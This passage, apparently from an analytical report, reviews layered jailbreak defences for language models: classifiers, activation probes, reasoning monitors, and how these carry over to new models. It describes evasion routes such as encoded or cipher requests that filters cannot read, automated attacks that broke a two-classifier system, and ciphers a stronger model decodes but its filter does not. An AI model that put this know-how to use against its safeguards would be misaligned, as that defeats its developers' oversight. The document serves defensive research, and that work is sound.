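The new design clearly saves a lot of computing. Its improvement in refusals is smaller. Compared with the recalibrated old design, the rate fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, a much smaller drop than in the paper's main comparison, which sets 0.05% against the 0.38% from 2025. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

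The evidence that the final system is the most robust is also weak. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that the general approach helps. However, the designs protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during the tests.

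Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the last two designs, but outside experts broke the two-classifier version with automated tools and substantial effort.

A probe is particularly useful against ciphers because it works from the main model's own processing of the text, whereas a separate filter may be unable to read a code that the main model can. Timm and colleagues make a similar argument for why probes can be harder to evade than text filters. Probes need careful calibration, however, and the one in Anthropic's tests flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

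### FAR.AI's case for several layers

Timm and colleagues compare a well-protected model to an aeroplane that can land safely after losing an engine. They recommend probes, filters on input and output, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. A reasoning monitor could catch an encoded request that gets an encoded answer, because the model may first work through the harmful content in plain words. Users do not see this reasoning, so developers need not train the model to follow users' instructions about the reasoning's style. The method depends on the reasoning reflecting what the model goes on to do.

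They also want filters to take account of the whole conversation, and models to give a developer's rules priority over a user's instructions. Giving priority to the developer's rules is the only measure on their list that changes the main model's own behaviour.

Using several filters helps only to the extent that they miss different attacks. Suppose two filters each miss 10 of 100 attacks. About one attack gets past both if their failures are unrelated, but all ten do if they miss the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore worked better than combining two classifiers, even though it used less compute.

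Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer of defense reduced successful attacks, using a sample of prompts from their red-teaming. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% after safety training. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. Safety training may have had a small effect partly because participants wrote these prompts to attack a system that already included it.

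FAR.AI could not make a comparable measurement for its leaderboard, because it had no way to switch off one layer at a time.

### What the next model inherits

The view that each model needs its own patches applies best to refusal training, because separate filters do not change when a developer replaces the model behind them. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did not refuse a type of request that its predecessor had refused, but the classifiers around it still blocked those requests.

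Developers can reuse some of their work on safeguards when they release a new model, as Anthropic has done. Cunningham and colleagues used the same general method to protect Claude Opus 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5. They cite the 2025 results as evidence that the classifier's robustness matters more than the robustness of the model it protects. Developers can also use the written rules, and the examples generated from them, to train new kinds of safeguard, including probes.

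Probes carry over least directly to a new model, because its activations are different and the probe must be refitted. Refitting takes only modest work. In one experiment, about a quarter of the existing training data was enough, and adding more did not improve the results.

A greater difficulty is that the new model may decode messages that the old filter cannot. Anthropic's separate classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and Zhu and colleagues found several ciphers that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode but Haiku 4.5 could not. A filter that was adequate for one model could therefore be inadequate for the next. Sharma and colleagues also train their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. This should cover some codes the classifier cannot decode, though it probably also blocks some harmless puzzles.

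Greater ability may also remove the accidental protection that exists when an attack makes a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in the form of two attacks that could evade the older classifiers, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

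Later models can therefore keep much of the protection developed for earlier ones, provided the developer preserves the data and rules, refits the probes and checks that the filters can still read what the model reads. Other companies' models do not gain this protection automatically. Timm and colleagues point out that Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, that OpenAI added layered defences to ChatGPT Agent that July, and that both companies have described their methods publicly. A year later, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still vulnerable to combinations of well-known tricks. Timm and colleagues advise developers to turn every jailbreak they find into a reusable template and test it on each later model, both alone and in combination with others.
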